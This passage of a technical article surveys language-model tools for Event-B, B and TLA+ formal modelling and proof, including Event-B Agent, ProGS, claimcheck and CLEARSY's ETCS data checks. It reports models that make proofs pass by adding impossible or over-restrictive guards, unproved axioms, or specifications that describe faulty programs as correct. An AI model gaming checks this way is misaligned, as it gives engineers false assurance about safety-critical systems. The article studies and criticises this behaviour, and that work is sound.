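| Event-B Agent | 97.9% | 97.1% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| – without planning or repair guidance | 95.6% | 83.6% | 77.0% | – |
| – with planning only | 96.5% | 89.6% | 83.5% | 67.7% |
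| – with repair guidance only | 96.9% | 94.9% | 86.7% | – |

The models had 182 proof obligations on average, so even the full system left four or five per model unproved, whereas the large industrial B projects left none.

Open refinement obligations are particularly serious because Wang and colleagues count a requirement as fulfilled in the machine that introduces it and assume that it still holds in all later ones. That follows only if each later machine refines the one before. For the nine systems with the most requirements, their full method proved 82.1% of the refinement obligations, compared with 46.5% for planning without repair guidance. The rest remained open, so the score of 93.7% for fulfilled requirements in this group depends partly on that assumption.

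The version without planning or guidance still received the results from ProB and the provers. It proved more obligations than GPT-5 did without this feedback, but covered fewer requirements. This may be because deleting a difficult invariant also deletes its obligations.

Event-B Agent averaged 74 minutes and 57 language model calls per system. But Wang and colleagues had written the requirements themselves, and some are close to being Event-B events. For example, one requirement is that if f(i) < f(j), the search sets j to i and increases i. Much of the time spent formalising requirements for the Canarsie line probably went into making them this precise.

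### A train that never departs

A model can be wrong even if Rodin proves every obligation. Suppose a train must not move with its doors open:

```
variables   speed, doors
invariant   doors = open  ⇒  speed = 0

event depart
    where speed = 0
    then speed := 1
```

The obligation for *depart* fails because the doors may be open. The right repair is to add the guard *doors = closed*. But the guard *speed > 0* also makes the proof succeed:

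```
speed = 0,  speed > 0   ⊢   (doors = open  ⇒  1 = 0)
```

No speed is both zero and greater than zero, so the guard is always false and all the event's obligations hold trivially, as in the first section. The train can never depart, and if its doors can still open and close, a deadlock check will not reveal the problem. Someone has to use ProB to check whether *depart* can ever occur, or run the model and observe its behaviour.

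The study's measure of faithfulness would also miss this error. The language model labels each part of the Event-B model with the requirement it is meant to express, and the team manually corrected labels in the wrong format. A requirement counts as covered if a labelled part is present without errors, and as fulfilled if Rodin has also proved the associated obligations. Here, *depart* would carry the label for "a stationary train with closed doors can depart", and Rodin would prove all its obligations, so the requirement would count as fulfilled.

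Some of the recommended repairs add axioms, which Rodin does not require anyone to prove. If a proof needs x = y and only f(x) = f(y) is known, one rule suggests adding, "if suitable", an axiom that f(x) = f(y) implies x = y. If f gives the speed of each train, this axiom means that no two trains ever travel at the same speed. Wang and colleagues argue that their repairs are sound because the provers check every obligation, but the provers do not check the axioms.

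### Proved models that behave wrongly

A largely overlapping team found this kind of error in practice. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches*, tested Event-B Agent again on the same 27 systems, this time with the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini. They also recorded runs of a correct reference model for each system and scored how well the generated models reproduced them:

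| Method | Requirements fulfilled | Agreement with reference runs (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent without proofs | 77.8% | 0.63 |
| PAT-Agent | 75.7% | 0.30 |
| Event-B Agent | 94.1% | 0.49 |
| ProGS, the team's new method | 90.3% | 0.70 |
| ProGS without structural checks | 96.2% | 0.60 |

Event-B Agent fulfilled far more requirements than the simple agent, but its models behaved less like the reference models. In a sorting program, for example, it had to prove that moving the smallest remaining value into place keeps the sorted part in order. It added a guard that allows the move only if this value is already in the right place. The model therefore works on the list 1, 2, 3 but gets stuck on 3, 1, 2.

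ProGS arranges the events as a tree of cases and checks that the cases at each branch together cover every situation there. If a repair restricts one event, another event must handle the excluded states. These checks lowered the share of fulfilled requirements but improved the behaviour. They might still accept a train model that handles every excluded state with an event that does nothing.

ProGS also reduced the number of language model calls that repair needed for each additional obligation proved, from 7.1 to 2.4. Across the 27 systems, 38 obligations remained unproved.

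### Comparing the formula with the requirement

A second language model can help find such errors by translating the formal text back into English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model describes a specification without seeing the requirement, and another compares the description with the requirement. For *depart*, the description would say that the train departs when its speed is both zero and greater than zero, which is easy to recognise as a mistake.

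The tests covered mathematical statements and contracts for programs in the language Dafny. The method detected 94.5% of the 182 deliberately faulty contracts, all of which passed formal verification. Averaged over correct and faulty contracts, it was right in 93.1% of cases, compared with 84.0% for a single model shown both texts. The tests did not include Event-B, where an error may depend on several events together.

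A language model can also write a specification to fit a mistake in the program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs together with the correct requirements. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. With GPT-5.5, 33 faulty programs passed verification, 27 of them because the specification described the faulty behaviour as correct. The team switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these figures probably understate what the models can do.

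### Railway rules drafted by Claude

CLEARSY has given a language model a narrower task. ETCS, the European train control system, relies on large amounts of data about each line, such as speed limits and the positions of balises, the beacons that send information to passing trains. In 2019 a French high-speed train crossed a switch at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. Investigators recommended using verification, testing and formal-proof tools when assessing checks of ETCS data.

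The pipeline in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* expresses each rule as a formula in B notation. The data do not change, so it needs no B machines or refinement. A solver approved for checking the most critical railway software evaluates the formulas and lists any violations. These checks are newer on main lines than on metros.

Anthropic's model Claude drafted all 82 rules in the collection. Only 22 come from the ETCS specifications, and the other 60 are engineering and consistency rules. CLEARSY had extracted 147 rules from the specifications, of which 43 can be checked with the available track data. Checking most of the others requires a simulation of the on-board computer, detailed decoding of messages, or knowledge of operating procedures.

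In a test with deliberate errors in the data, the solver applied 42 rules in about five minutes. The data violated seven rules, in each case because of a planted error, and passed 28. The other seven rules had no relevant data, and the solver reports these separately because they would otherwise pass trivially. A rule about the length of loops would pass at a station without loops, for example, much as the obligations for *depart* do. The team had so far run only three rules on a realistic database.

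The solver cannot detect that a rule is too narrow. For example, one rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart, but its formula compares only balises on the same section of track, so two balises 3 metres apart on either side of a section boundary would pass. The team lists checks across boundaries among the rules it still has to write.

CLEARSY therefore has engineers review everything Claude drafts, including whether each rule matches the specification. It already required a second engineer to review rules written by people. Reviewers and tools caught several of Claude's mistakes, such as confusing a position within a section with a position on the whole line.

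The team's main example of a successful safeguard is less convincing. Claude wrote a scenario file for a train simulator, which rejected it because two checksums were missing. This shows that the simulator rejects incomplete files, but not that it would reject a complete file with a dangerous speed limit.

Next, CLEARSY wants to let signalling engineers ask questions in ordinary language, such as which balises are too close together. The language model would propose a change to the data, the solver would recheck the affected rules, and the engineer would confirm the change. Real projects would need to run the model on private computers, because customers' data are confidential. CLEARSY expects a weaker local model to need more human review, but has not yet published how long the reviews take.

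### Cheaper proofs and more reliable ones

Language models can also write proofs for models that people have designed. CLEARSY (2024) listed a connection between Atelier B and generative AI for writing proof scripts. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) uses a language model to split difficult claims into smaller ones in TLA+, another language for modelling systems as states.

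This saves work only if people can trust the resulting proofs. Bergeron and Trélat (2026), in *BARReL*, used Atelier B's interactive prover to prove that some integer is not an integer. They proposed the smallest element of the empty set as this integer, and the prover accepted the proof without checking that such an element exists, which it does not. They also found an invalid rule in the tool's database. An engineer is unlikely to propose an undefined value by accident, but a language model that tries commands until a proof succeeds might.

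BARReL transfers the obligations to Lean, a proof assistant with a small core that checks every proof. Lean would accept the same step only with a proof that the empty set has a smallest element. This approach is more reliable but currently takes more manual work, because Atelier B's automatic provers left fewer obligations to prove by hand in the case study.

*Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel, 2026) describes how more than 600 proof rules were built into ProB, which can now check Rodin's proof obligations independently. Its automatic proof search is still preliminary and mainly useful for short proofs. Users can save a proof and replay it after a small change to the model, which should reduce repeated work.

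For CSP, most of the work is writing the processes, since FDR checks refinement automatically. PAT-Agent originally wrote models in CSP#, a dialect of CSP with variables and program statements. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 never produced a formal model that compiled at the first attempt, so the researchers had to correct the models by hand. In the later tests on the 27 Event-B systems, the four main methods scored between 86% and 98% for correct syntax after automatic repairs. Engineers will therefore spend less time correcting notation, but they must still check whether a model that compiles describes the right system.
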